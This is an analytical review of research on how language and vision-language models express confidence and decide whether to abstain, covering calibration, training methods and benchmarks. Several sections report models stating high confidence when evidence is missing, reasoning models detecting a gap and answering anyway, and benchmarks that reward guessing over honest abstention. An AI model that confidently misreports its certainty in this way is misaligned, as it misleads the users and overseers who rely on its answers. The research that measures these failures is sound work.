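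Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B each took two multiple-choice tests without extended reasoning, which makes eight combinations of model and test. The tests were a four-option version of the factual quiz SimpleQA and ten-option science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. Token probability here means the probability of the option letter after temperature scaling fitted on separate questions. The last column of the table gives the AUROC for predicting the later decision minus the AUROC for predicting correctness.

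| Confidence signal | AUROC for correctness | Extra AUROC for the later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 |
| Stated, ten labelled classes | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 |

Token probability predicted the decision whether to abstain about as well as it predicted correctness, with a median difference of 0.02. Labelled confidence predicted the decision better in every combination, by a median of 0.13. The pattern held when the abstention prompt omitted its cautionary sentence, although the models abstained less.

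That gap alone doesn't prove much, because it could appear even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose the model abstained whenever that estimate fell below 0.5. The estimate would predict abstention perfectly but correctness imperfectly, since some answers with a 0.6 chance of being right are wrong.

Kumaran therefore tested the part of stated confidence that token probability couldn't account for. This part still predicted the later decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49. In the reverse test, the part of token probability that stated confidence couldn't account for still predicted both correctness, at 0.69, and the decision, at 0.63.

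Kumaran found that stated confidence, after controlling for token probability, predicted the later decision but not correctness. A separate commitment signal could explain this, but so could a noisy estimate of correctness that feeds both the stated number and the decision, because that adjustment would leave the noise. The analysis can't easily distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, the part of stated confidence that goes beyond token probability is almost no help in predicting errors, so the difference matters little to someone reading the number.

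Evidence from inside the models supports the commitment account more directly. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4's activations just after it answered but before it saw the abstention prompt. They predicted whether the model would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The activations fell into two clusters, and the smaller one held 15.7% of the cases, close to the 15.3% in which the model later abstained. Before the model answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the signal that predicts abstention forms after it answers.

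Kumaran found the direction in the model's activations that separates high from low stated confidence, removed the part it shared with token probability, and shifted the activations along the remainder. Shifting them towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often.

A made-up case shows why a commitment signal is a poor estimate of error. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It stands by 90, of which 60 are right, and withdraws 10, of which 4 are right. If its stated confidence is 1 for every answer it stands by and 0 for every answer it withdraws, that confidence predicts commitment perfectly. But its AUROC for correctness is only 0.55, and 30 wrong answers have a confidence of 1. A prompt or training run that made the model more willing to answer would raise its confidence further without making any answer more accurate.

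Kumaran stresses that stated confidence still separates right from wrong answers better than chance. The models also abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones in every combination, by 3 to 22 percentage points, so whether a model commits to an answer gives some information about errors.

### Models that reason before answering

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four models that write out their reasoning before answering: Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in thinking mode. The four tests included free-form questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Stated confidence again predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test and by a median of 0.16.

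Token probability did worse here than before. In four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compute it, stated confidence was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. By the time a reasoning model writes its final answer, it has usually already chosen that answer in the preceding text, so the probability of the last few tokens no longer shows how much doubt there was along the way.

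Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, traced this effect in vision-language models. They ran four open models on four sets of questions about images, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. In one example, a model gives a length as 3 inches when it is 2. It makes the same mistake without reasoning, but when it reasons, the probability it assigns to "3" rises as the written reasoning approaches that answer.

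They scored each confidence signal by how quickly the error rate falls when one rejects the least confident answers first. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. These are the scores for Qwen3-VL-8B, first without and then with step-by-step reasoning:

| Question set | Token probability | Yes/no self-judgement | Agreement of 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
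| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.35 → 0.68 |
| MMMU-Pro Vision (expert questions) | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.43 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds) | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.71 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.26 |

With reasoning, token probability became a worse guide to correctness on every task, even MathVista, where reasoning raised accuracy from 64% to 70%. Agreement remained as good a guide or improved on every task except pet breeds, where reasoning helps little. The self-judgement column is a yes-or-no version of P(True).

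To test their explanation, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA responses whose reasoning already contained the final answer and blanked out each mention of it there. Token probability's ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it had without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The final answer stayed the same, so the repeated mentions had been inflating its probability whether it was right or wrong.

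This overconfidence is in the token probabilities, so it doesn't show that reasoning makes a model's stated confidence worse. Tao and colleagues found that Qwen3's thinking mode improved its uncertainty estimates overall, and that reasoning cut the share of highly overconfident predictions by more than 20%. For a reasoning model, agreement between samples seems the safest measure of confidence when it is practical to sample several answers.

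### Vision-language models

Stated confidence about images is often too high and barely changes with difficulty. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asked vision-language models to state their confidence in each answer, on tests that included university-level image questions (MMMU-Pro), diagrams, mathematics and lecture videos. Most models that don't reason through images had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.25 on most tests. The table compares one of them, GPT-4.1, with o3, an OpenAI model that can work with the image while it reasons.

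| Test | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 ECE | o3 accuracy | o3 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMMMU, perception | 74.9% | 0.225 | 74.6% | 0.073 |
| MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 0.321 | 73.7% | 0.047 |
| MathVista | 47.9% | 0.485 | 50.0% | 0.242 |
| MathVision | 43.0% | 0.535 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| VideoMMMU, adaptation | 40.8% | 0.549 | 41.7% | 0.092 |

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding its ECE and accuracy gives its average confidence. For GPT-4.1, the sum is 0.96 or 0.97 in every row. If GPT-4.1 was overconfident in every bin, its average stated confidence hardly changed while its accuracy fell from 75% to 41%.

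o3's average confidence did differ between question sets. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the expected calibration error (ECE), so o3's was at least 0.69 on MMMU-Pro and at most 0.51 on the adaptation questions, which ask a model to apply what a video taught to a new problem. But even o3 was poorly calibrated on MathVista, where its ECE was 0.242.

Xuan and colleagues credit reasoning with images for the difference. They may be right, but only two models in the study, o3 and o4-mini, reason this way, and both come from OpenAI. OpenAI's text-reasoning model o1 had an ECE of 0.245 on MMMU-Pro, better than GPT-4.1 but worse than o4-mini at 0.174. Other changes in how OpenAI trained the newer models could have contributed.

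Xuan and colleagues found that most models were worse calibrated when a problem was given as a picture than when the same problem was given as text, for example a function drawn as a graph rather than written as an equation. For Qwen2.5-VL 72B, the overall ECE was 0.431 with pictures and 0.200 with text, and for GPT-4.1 it was 0.216 and 0.131. The exceptions were o3 and a few individual subject areas. Testing a model's stated confidence only on typed documents could therefore make it seem more reliable than it would be on photographs of them.

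None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 within days of each other, yet the two differed, so some newer models may share the older ones' faults and others may not.

### What "very likely" means

Hedging words read more naturally than percentages, but they work only if the reader and the model attach similar probabilities to them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected people's numerical readings of 115 expressions from studies in psychology and decision science, with an average of 336 ratings each. Then they worked out which numbers would best predict whether a model's answers were right when it used the same expressions. These are some of the results for GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of school science questions:

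| Expression | People's reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| confident | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The right-hand column shows how strongly each phrase indicated that the answer was right, not what number GPT-4o itself would assign to the phrase. A reader who took "very likely" at its usual value of 0.85 would have trusted those answers far too much, while answers marked "I think" were slightly more reliable than the phrase suggests.

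The individual values should be treated with caution because Duan and colleagues fitted them on 300 questions per dataset and some expressions are rare. A value of exactly zero for "likely" may rest on a handful of wrong answers. The general finding is better supported. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranking GPT-4o's answers by people's readings did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.41, and using the fitted values raised it to about 0.6. Values fitted to one model also worked fairly well on others, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72 on SciQ.

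A fitted table does not help a reader who sees only the words unless the software puts a number next to the phrase or rewords it. The same is true for a general hedge such as "your degree should qualify". The applicant will read "should" in its usual sense, regardless of how strongly the word indicates that the answer is correct.

### Whether training helps

Training can lower the error in stated confidence considerably, and the most principled methods do it with the Brier penalty. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wild guess then never costs anything, and the model has no reason to express doubt. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the payment in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model states a confidence c with its answer, and the reward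 is

reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As with the Brier score, the best policy is to state the true probability p of being right, and the expected reward is then p². That grows with p, so it also pays to choose the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone wouldn't ensure that, since a model could give answers it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and never pay a penalty. Damani and colleagues report better calibration than ordinary reinforcement learning gives, without a loss of accuracy, on new tasks as well as the training tasks.

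Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the same idea without reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, their method looks at the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100, and computes

loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

If a model gives a wrong answer and puts a probability of 0.8 on stating a confidence of "90" and 0.2 on "50", its loss is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.5², or about 0.70. Training shifts probability towards the lower number when the answer is wrong and towards the higher number when it is right. This requires only a label for whether each answer was right, not a correct confidence for the model to copy.

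Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps, and tested them on HotpotQA and four tasks the models had not been trained on. The last two columns show the average expected calibration error (ECE) over those four tasks.

| Model | HotpotQA before | HotpotQA after | Other tasks before | Other tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
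| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The improvement carried over only in part. Llama's ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.04 on trivia questions, but only from 0.147 to 0.139 on StrategyQA, a set of questions with unstated reasoning steps. Qwen remained badly calibrated even on the task it was trained on. After training on percentages, the models also ranked their answers better than the untrained models did when the prompt asked for "high", "medium" or "low" instead, so they had learned something more general than which number to write.

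Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, try to make a model's stated confidence more faithful. They train the model to state a confidence that matches a target based on how often its repeated answers are right, how much its wrong answers differ from each other, and how often it declines to answer. They report better calibration on six question-answering datasets, some outside the training material, with no loss in the ability to answer. Because the target includes a measure of correctness, the result doesn't show that faithfulness to a purely internal signal would have been enough.

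Kumaran raises a difficulty for all such training. If the stated number comes from an internal state organised around commitment, training may have to change that state as well as the number, without harming the model's ability to withhold doubtful answers. The results for RLCR and ConfTuner don't show whether training changed the state or only the number.

The training questions also have a known answer that the model can usually reach. For the stained receipt with ten equally likely fares, the best stated confidence is 0.1, which gives an expected RLCR reward of only 0.01. Stating 0.9 would give an expected reward of -0.63, so RLCR strongly favors the lower number. But training gives the model this incentive only if it includes questions that the evidence can't settle.

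## Whether confidence falls when evidence is removed

When evidence is removed, a model's confidence should fall by as much as the loss lowers its chance of being right, not in proportion to how much material is removed. Cropping the blank margin off a photograph of a clean taxi receipt might remove a third of the pixels, but the fare stays just as easy to read, so confidence should not change. A coffee stain over one digit might cover only 1% of the pixels but cut the chance of getting the fare right from nearly 1 to 0.1, so confidence should fall just as sharply.

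Let a be a model's accuracy on a set of questions with full evidence and c its average confidence, and let a′ and c′ be the same quantities with reduced evidence. The requirement is

c − c′ = a − a′

This is weaker than calibration. A model that starts out five points overconfident can meet it and still be five points overconfident afterwards.

A correct average drop in confidence can also hide errors on individual questions, much as pooling can hide miscalibration. A model might lose too little confidence when the missing evidence was needed to answer the question and too much when it wasn't. The most informative experiments therefore separate the questions that lost necessary evidence from the rest.

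### Removing frames from a video

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested whether a model's confidence falls when it has fewer video frames to work from. The test used 300 multiple-choice questions about short clips from the NExT-QA dataset, split equally among questions about description, the order of events, and why or how something happened. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash received up to 18 frames from each clip, chose one of five answers and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. It then answered the same questions from only six frames, spread evenly over the clip.

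When evidence was removed, the error rate rose from 23.6% to 27.4%, but the mean stated confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804 and the median stayed at 0.9. Ortiz concludes that confidence thresholds give control that is "not epistemic", because the model's confidence does not reflect how much information it has.

These numbers only weakly support that conclusion. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points and mean confidence by 2.8, so confidence fell by nearly as much as it should have. Ortiz compares the fall in confidence with the 67% fall in the number of frames, but a proportional cut would have reduced mean confidence to about 0.28 when the model was still right 73% of the time. Ortiz acknowledges that frames from a short clip often repeat one another. Heavier image compression, which Ortiz tried as a control, also discards a lot of data but raised the error rate by only 0.6 points.

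The unchanged median is not very informative either, because the model mostly stated a few round values and the median could not move until more than half of the answers fell below 0.9. The share of answers at 0.9 or above did fall, from 64% to 55%.

The model did well at a fixed confidence threshold, because its confidence fell enough with fewer frames to keep the error rate steady. When Ortiz withheld every answer with a stated confidence below 0.71, the error rate among the rest was 9.4% with 18 frames and 9.3% with six, while the share of questions answered fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. In one example, the model correctly identifies from 18 frames how a brown dog keeps a white dog down, with a confidence of 1.00. With six frames, it gets the answer wrong, with a confidence of 0.70. Ortiz presents this as overconfidence, but the 0.71 threshold would have withheld the answer.

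However, the steady error rate hides a difference between the types of question. The counts below follow from the percentages that Ortiz gives for each group of 100 questions at the 0.71 threshold:

| Type of question | Answered with 18 frames | Wrong | Answered with 6 frames | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why or how | 57 | 3 | 40 | 1 |
| Order of events | 53 | 9 | 40 | 3 |
| Description | 81 | 6 | 81 | 11 |

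With fewer frames, the model became more cautious on questions about causes and the order of events. It did not become more cautious on questions about descriptions, although its accuracy before any filtering fell most on these, from 85.7% to 79.8%. This supports Ortiz's conclusion better than the median does, but the drop in accuracy amounts to five extra wrong answers.

Ortiz also gave the model six frames from only the first half of each clip, or only the second half. This is a harsher test, because no number of frames from the first half can show how a clip ends. A separate prompt asked for just the letter of the answer, so that Ortiz could read the token probabilities of the five options:

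| Frames shown | Accuracy | Mean token probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18, whole clip | 82.4% | 0.871 | 4.7 points |
| 6, whole clip | 81.3% | 0.876 | 6.3 points |
| 6, first half | 77.3% | 0.861 | 8.8 points |
| 6, second half | 78.7% | 0.872 | 8.5 points |

Accuracy fell by 5.1 points with the first half and 3.7 with the second, but token probability barely changed, so the gap between them nearly doubled. This is the paper's best evidence that a confidence signal can fail to fall when evidence is missing. It is still weak evidence, because 5.1 points is only about 15 of 300 questions and chance could explain part of the difference.

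When half the clip was removed, the model's stated confidence fell on average by about as much as its accuracy, unlike its token probability. Stated confidence fell by 2.6 and 1.8 points in the half-clip conditions, while accuracy with the same prompt fell by 2.1 and 1.7. Both findings come from one model from around the start of 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

### Masked, noisy and missing images

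A model with no image should have no confidence in what the image shows. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested seven open vision-language models, mainly on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Without the picture, accuracy fell from 94–98% to 50–57%, about what guessing would give.

Lan and colleagues then added "unknown" as a third possible answer. They removed the image in one test and mixed it with heavy random noise in another. The accuracy column comes from the version with only "yes" and "no":

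| Model | Accuracy with heavy noise | "Unknown" with heavy noise | "Unknown" with no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 54% | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60% | 81% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65% | 3% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 71% | 1% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Molmo-7B | 75% | 16% | 0% |

A model that is right 71% of the time from a noisy picture can reasonably keep answering. The two models that usually chose "unknown" for noisy pictures were also the least accurate on them, so their choice seems sensible. But neither ever chose "unknown" when there was no picture, even though they had less evidence then. They may have learned to react to visible damage without learning to check whether they have any evidence.

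The models' token probabilities did respond to the loss. Lan and colleagues measured the margin between the two answers:

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

If Δ is 3, "yes" is about 20 times as probable as "no". If Δ falls to 1, "yes" is less than three times as probable, but the model still answers "yes". The margins shrank as the researchers weakened the images, and without an image neither answer was much more probable than the other.

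The margin does not fall far enough when the rest of the scene still suggests the object. Lan and colleagues used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated, so the right answer became "no". The models still answered "yes" between 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) and 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of the time. On average, their margins also favoured "yes" more than when they were given no image. Somebody who sees a baseball field may well expect a glove, but should stop expecting one after clearly seeing something else in its place.

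### Evidence that gives only the general category

Text can also suggest an answer without settling it. Joren and colleagues found that language models often answer wrongly instead of abstaining when the context is insufficient, but the label "insufficient" doesn't distinguish passages that narrow down the answer from passages that don't help at all.

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, separate the two. One of their questions asks which disease the drug lovastatin treats, and the answer in their database is a form of familial hyperlipidemia. The model reads one of three kinds of page:

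- A named page gives the specific disease.
- A family-only page gives a broader category, here "hyperlipidemia".
- A silent page discusses the drug but gives neither.

The questions come from PrimeKG, a database that links drugs to diseases. Each question offers five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". In the main analysis, all four wrong diseases are closely related to the right one, so the name of the disease family is usually not enough to identify the answer.

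The table shows how often three small open models declined to answer. The last column is an estimate of how much the family name itself changed that rate, in percentage points:

| Model | Declined, silent page | Declined, family-only page | Estimated effect of family name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8% | 55.3% | −1.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0% | 18.1% | −22.1 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 43.3% | −18.2 |

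The estimate is needed because the two kinds of page go with different questions. With no page, Qwen2.5-7B declined 32.1% of the questions that have family-only pages and 59.4% of those that have silent pages. Adding the page raised these rates by 23.3 and 24.4 points, so the estimated effect of the family name is the difference, 1.1 points. Almost all of Qwen's drop from 83.8% with silent pages to 55.3% with family-only pages comes from the difference between the questions. Averaged over the three models, the effect of the family name is 13.8 points (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 20.3).

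Rayeed and colleagues also ran an experiment that kept the question fixed and changed only the page. For each of 130 questions whose pages named the disease, they made one version that replaced the disease with its family and another that deleted every sentence mentioning the disease. On average, the models declined 17.4 percentage points less often with the family name than with the sentences deleted. In this experiment the effect was also large for Qwen2.5-7B, which declined 43.8% of the time with the family name and 70.0% without it. This is good evidence that the family name itself makes models more willing to answer.

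This result is weaker evidence that the extra answers are bad. Keeping the family name added 12.3 points of correct answers and only 5.1 points of wrong ones, compared with deleting the sentence. This may be partly because the family name sometimes helped to eliminate options. Only 106 of the 300 questions with named pages had four closely related wrong diseases, so at least 24 of the 130 edited questions had a wrong option that was not closely related.

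The results were less favourable for the unedited family-only pages. Compared with silent pages, and after the same correction for differences between the questions, they increased wrong answers by 7.7 percentage points and correct answers by 6.1. When the models chose to answer, they were right 84% to 95% of the time with named pages but only 45% to 59% of the time with family-only pages.

Rayeed and colleagues repeated the test on GloBI, a database of which species eat, parasitise or pollinate which others. In this version, a family-only page gives the genus or family of the species in question. These pages raised the share of wrong answers by 11.6 percentage points and the share of correct answers by only 2.7. When the models answered, they were right 22% to 28% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five species.

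### Why a hint can do more harm than an irrelevant page

A true statement cannot harm a reader who uses it properly, since that reader could always ignore it, so any harm comes from how the model responds to it. Suppose that, when given a page that has no information about the answer, a model answers 10 questions out of 100 and is right 10% of the time, so it gets nine wrong. A hint raises its accuracy to 50%, but it now answers 60 questions and gets 30 wrong. Each answer is five times as likely to be right, but the number of wrong answers more than triples because the model answers six times as many questions.

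Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do. With the silent page, 90 questions go unanswered instead of 40. In some settings the extra unanswered questions do little harm, while a wrong diagnosis or drug can injure somebody.

The effect of partial evidence also depends on what it is compared with. On the drug questions, the rate of wrong answers was 11.0 points lower with a family-only page than with no page. It was 18.8 points lower with a silent page, apparently because an irrelevant page makes models more likely to admit that they can't tell. Partial evidence therefore led to more wrong answers than irrelevant evidence, but fewer than no evidence. On the species questions, partial evidence led to slightly more wrong answers than no page, mostly because of OLMo 2, whose rate rose from 22.8% to 34.4%.

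A confidence score could limit the damage if it fell along with accuracy, but it barely did. The confidence here is the token probability of the chosen letter. Rayeed and colleagues give its average separately for right and wrong answers, and combining the two gives the overall averages in this table:

| Model | Named: right | Named: mean confidence | Family-only: right | Family-only: mean confidence |
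|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 0.98 | 59% | 0.95 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 84% | 0.93 | 46% | 0.82 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 91% | 0.93 | 53% | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96% | 0.99 | 58% | 0.98 |

Accuracy is 36 to 38 points lower with family-only pages than with named pages, but mean confidence is at most 11 points lower, and nearly the same for the largest model. This is much clearer evidence that confidence responds little to missing evidence than anything in the video experiment. Confidence also separates correct from incorrect answers less well on family-only pages, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 to 0.87 on named pages.

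Some answers are scored as wrong only because PrimeKG, the database used as the answer key, is missing entries. For the antibiotic moxifloxacin, whose page mentions only "pneumonia", PrimeKG lists *Klebsiella* pneumonia. Two models chose Legionnaires' disease, which the drug also treats but PrimeKG does not list. The true gaps are therefore somewhat smaller than those in the table, though missing entries would have to be very common to explain a gap of 36 points.

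Telling the models to decline when a passage gives only a broad category made them decline more often whatever the passage contained. The rate rose by 15.2 points when the passage gave only the family, by 14.0 when it gave neither the family nor the answer, and by 9.1 when it gave the answer, so the instruction did not teach the models to recognise the passages it was meant for. OLMo 2 declined much more often in all three cases, while Granite hardly changed.

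The models gave more useful answers when they could write their own. In a check on 120 questions without options, no model gave the exact disease from a family-only page, but between 17.5% and 45.0% of the answers gave the family. "Hyperlipidemia" is exactly what the page supports, and it would be a good answer if the model added that the page does not specify the type, though Rayeed and colleagues treat such answers as another kind of failure.

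### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

In other cases, the evidence lacks a fact needed to answer the question. A dog's owner might ask how much of a drug to give when the prescription is in milligrams per kilogram, but not mention the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a question like this to introduce its benchmark of 20 datasets and over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some of the questions lack information, while others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. For three of the datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems.

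A response counted as abstention if it avoided a definite answer, even if it answered part of the question or only added a caveat. By this generous standard, larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models trained for extended reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary versions they were trained from. Raising the reasoning limit for one of them from 512 to 4,096 tokens made its answers to solvable problems more accurate but did not improve its abstention, and sometimes made it worse.

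Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found much the same in newer open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including ones from the Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4 families. Their prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain if so. The reasoning versions still did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and the gap was larger than in the corresponding ordinary versions. The result may not apply to leading commercial models, which are much larger and may have been trained differently.

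The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than people. The comparison used 83 participants and 24 questions, and its design somewhat favoured the people, because they saw examples of both kinds of question beforehand and then chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", while the models had to point out unprompted that something was missing.

Models sometimes fail to notice that information is missing, but they can also notice and answer anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their written reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues had also seen models express doubt in their reasoning and then give a definite answer.

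Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured separately whether a model detected that information was missing and whether it abstained. A second language model judged detection from the reasoning, and the researchers checked the final answer for abstention. They used mathematics problems with a premise removed and parts of AbstentionBench, including a set of medical diagnosis questions.

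Out of 100 such questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected the problem in about 45 and abstained in about 19. It detected the problem but answered anyway in about 27, and failed to detect it in about 55. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the last two numbers are 32 and 47. Both models missed the problem more often than they detected it and answered anyway.

Gu and colleagues compared three ways to get models to abstain on unanswerable questions. The first was a prompt that told the model to check for missing information before solving the problem. The second was plain reinforcement learning, which rewarded abstaining on unanswerable questions and answering the others correctly. The third, Judge-Then-Solve, trained the model to write whether the question was answerable before attempting a solution, and to stop if it was not.

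| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, unchanged | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| with prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| with plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| with Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, unchanged | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| with prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| with plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
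| with Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

The prompt alone roughly tripled abstention in both models and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about three points. Instructions worked much better here than for family-only pages. A likely reason is that the model can't complete a calculation with a missing premise, but can still pick from several plausible answers when it has only a family name.

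After Judge-Then-Solve training, both models abstained in over 99% of cases where they detected a gap. This rate is partly a result of the training method, which rewards a model for ending its reasoning as soon as it writes that a question is unanswerable. Detecting the gap is harder to train. The DeepSeek model improved greatly, but the Qwen3 model still missed the gap in 27% of unanswerable questions, the same share as with the prompt alone.

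## Selective prediction: when to answer and when to abstain

Whatever its source, a confidence score can decide whether a system gives an answer at all. In selective prediction, a selector g assigns a score to the model's answer f(x) to a question x, and the system compares that score with a threshold γ:

output = f(x) if g(x) ≥ γ, otherwise "I don't know"

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those it answers. Suppose a model has answered ten questions. The table sorts the answers by confidence, and each row gives the coverage and risk for a threshold just low enough to let that answer through:

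| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.96 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.94 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.91 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.85 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.80 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.70 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.50 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

The last two columns, plotted against each other, form the risk-coverage curve. A higher threshold usually lowers the risk, but here going from 70% to 40% coverage raises the risk from 14% to 25%, because it removes three right answers and keeps the high-confidence wrong one.

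Researchers often summarise the curve as coverage at a stated risk, the largest coverage that keeps risk within a given limit. Here it is 70% at 15% risk but only 30% at either 10% or 1% risk, because the fourth answer is wrong and any threshold that accepts the fifth must also accept the fourth. A perfect selector would rank all seven right answers first and reach 70% coverage without an error. At strict limits, coverage depends mostly on the model's few most confident mistakes.

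### When a guess is worth the risk

A risk limit is one way to choose the threshold. Another is to weigh the cost of an error against the cost of abstaining, which gives a rule named after C. K. Chow, who studied character recognition in the 1950s. Let a right answer cost nothing, an error cost 1 and an abstention cost c, somewhere between 0 and 1. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average and abstaining costs c. Answering is cheaper only if 1 − p < c, or

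p > 1 − c

If an abstention does a tenth as much harm as an error, the system should answer only when p is above 0.9. On the stained receipt, each of the ten possible fares has a probability of 0.1, so the system should guess only if leaving the fare blank does more than nine-tenths as much harm as entering the wrong one.

An examiner can build the same rule into a marking scheme that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The average mark for answering is then

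p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p > t. This is Chow's rule with t = 1 − c. The last two columns of the table give the average mark for a wild guess at the fare and for an answer that is more likely right than wrong:

| t | Penalty for an error | Average mark if p = 0.1 | Average mark if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
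| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −3.0 |

The first row is ordinary accuracy. Under it, even the wild guess earns 0.1 marks on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is never worse than abstaining.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong marking is part of the reason models invent answers. Developers choose models and training methods by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks count only right answers. A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, April 2026), includes a short proof that abstaining is never the best strategy under this marking. Whatever a test-taker believes about the question, at least one possible answer has some chance of earning the mark, while abstaining has none.

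Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for expressing uncertainty. The other, WildBench, gives a little. In their example from SimpleQA, a factual quiz, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

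In an experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether accuracy would discourage a developer from adding a simple safeguard. A model answers each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they don't, it abstains. The error rates in this table follow from the difference between each model's accuracy and its score with a penalty of 1:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
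|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
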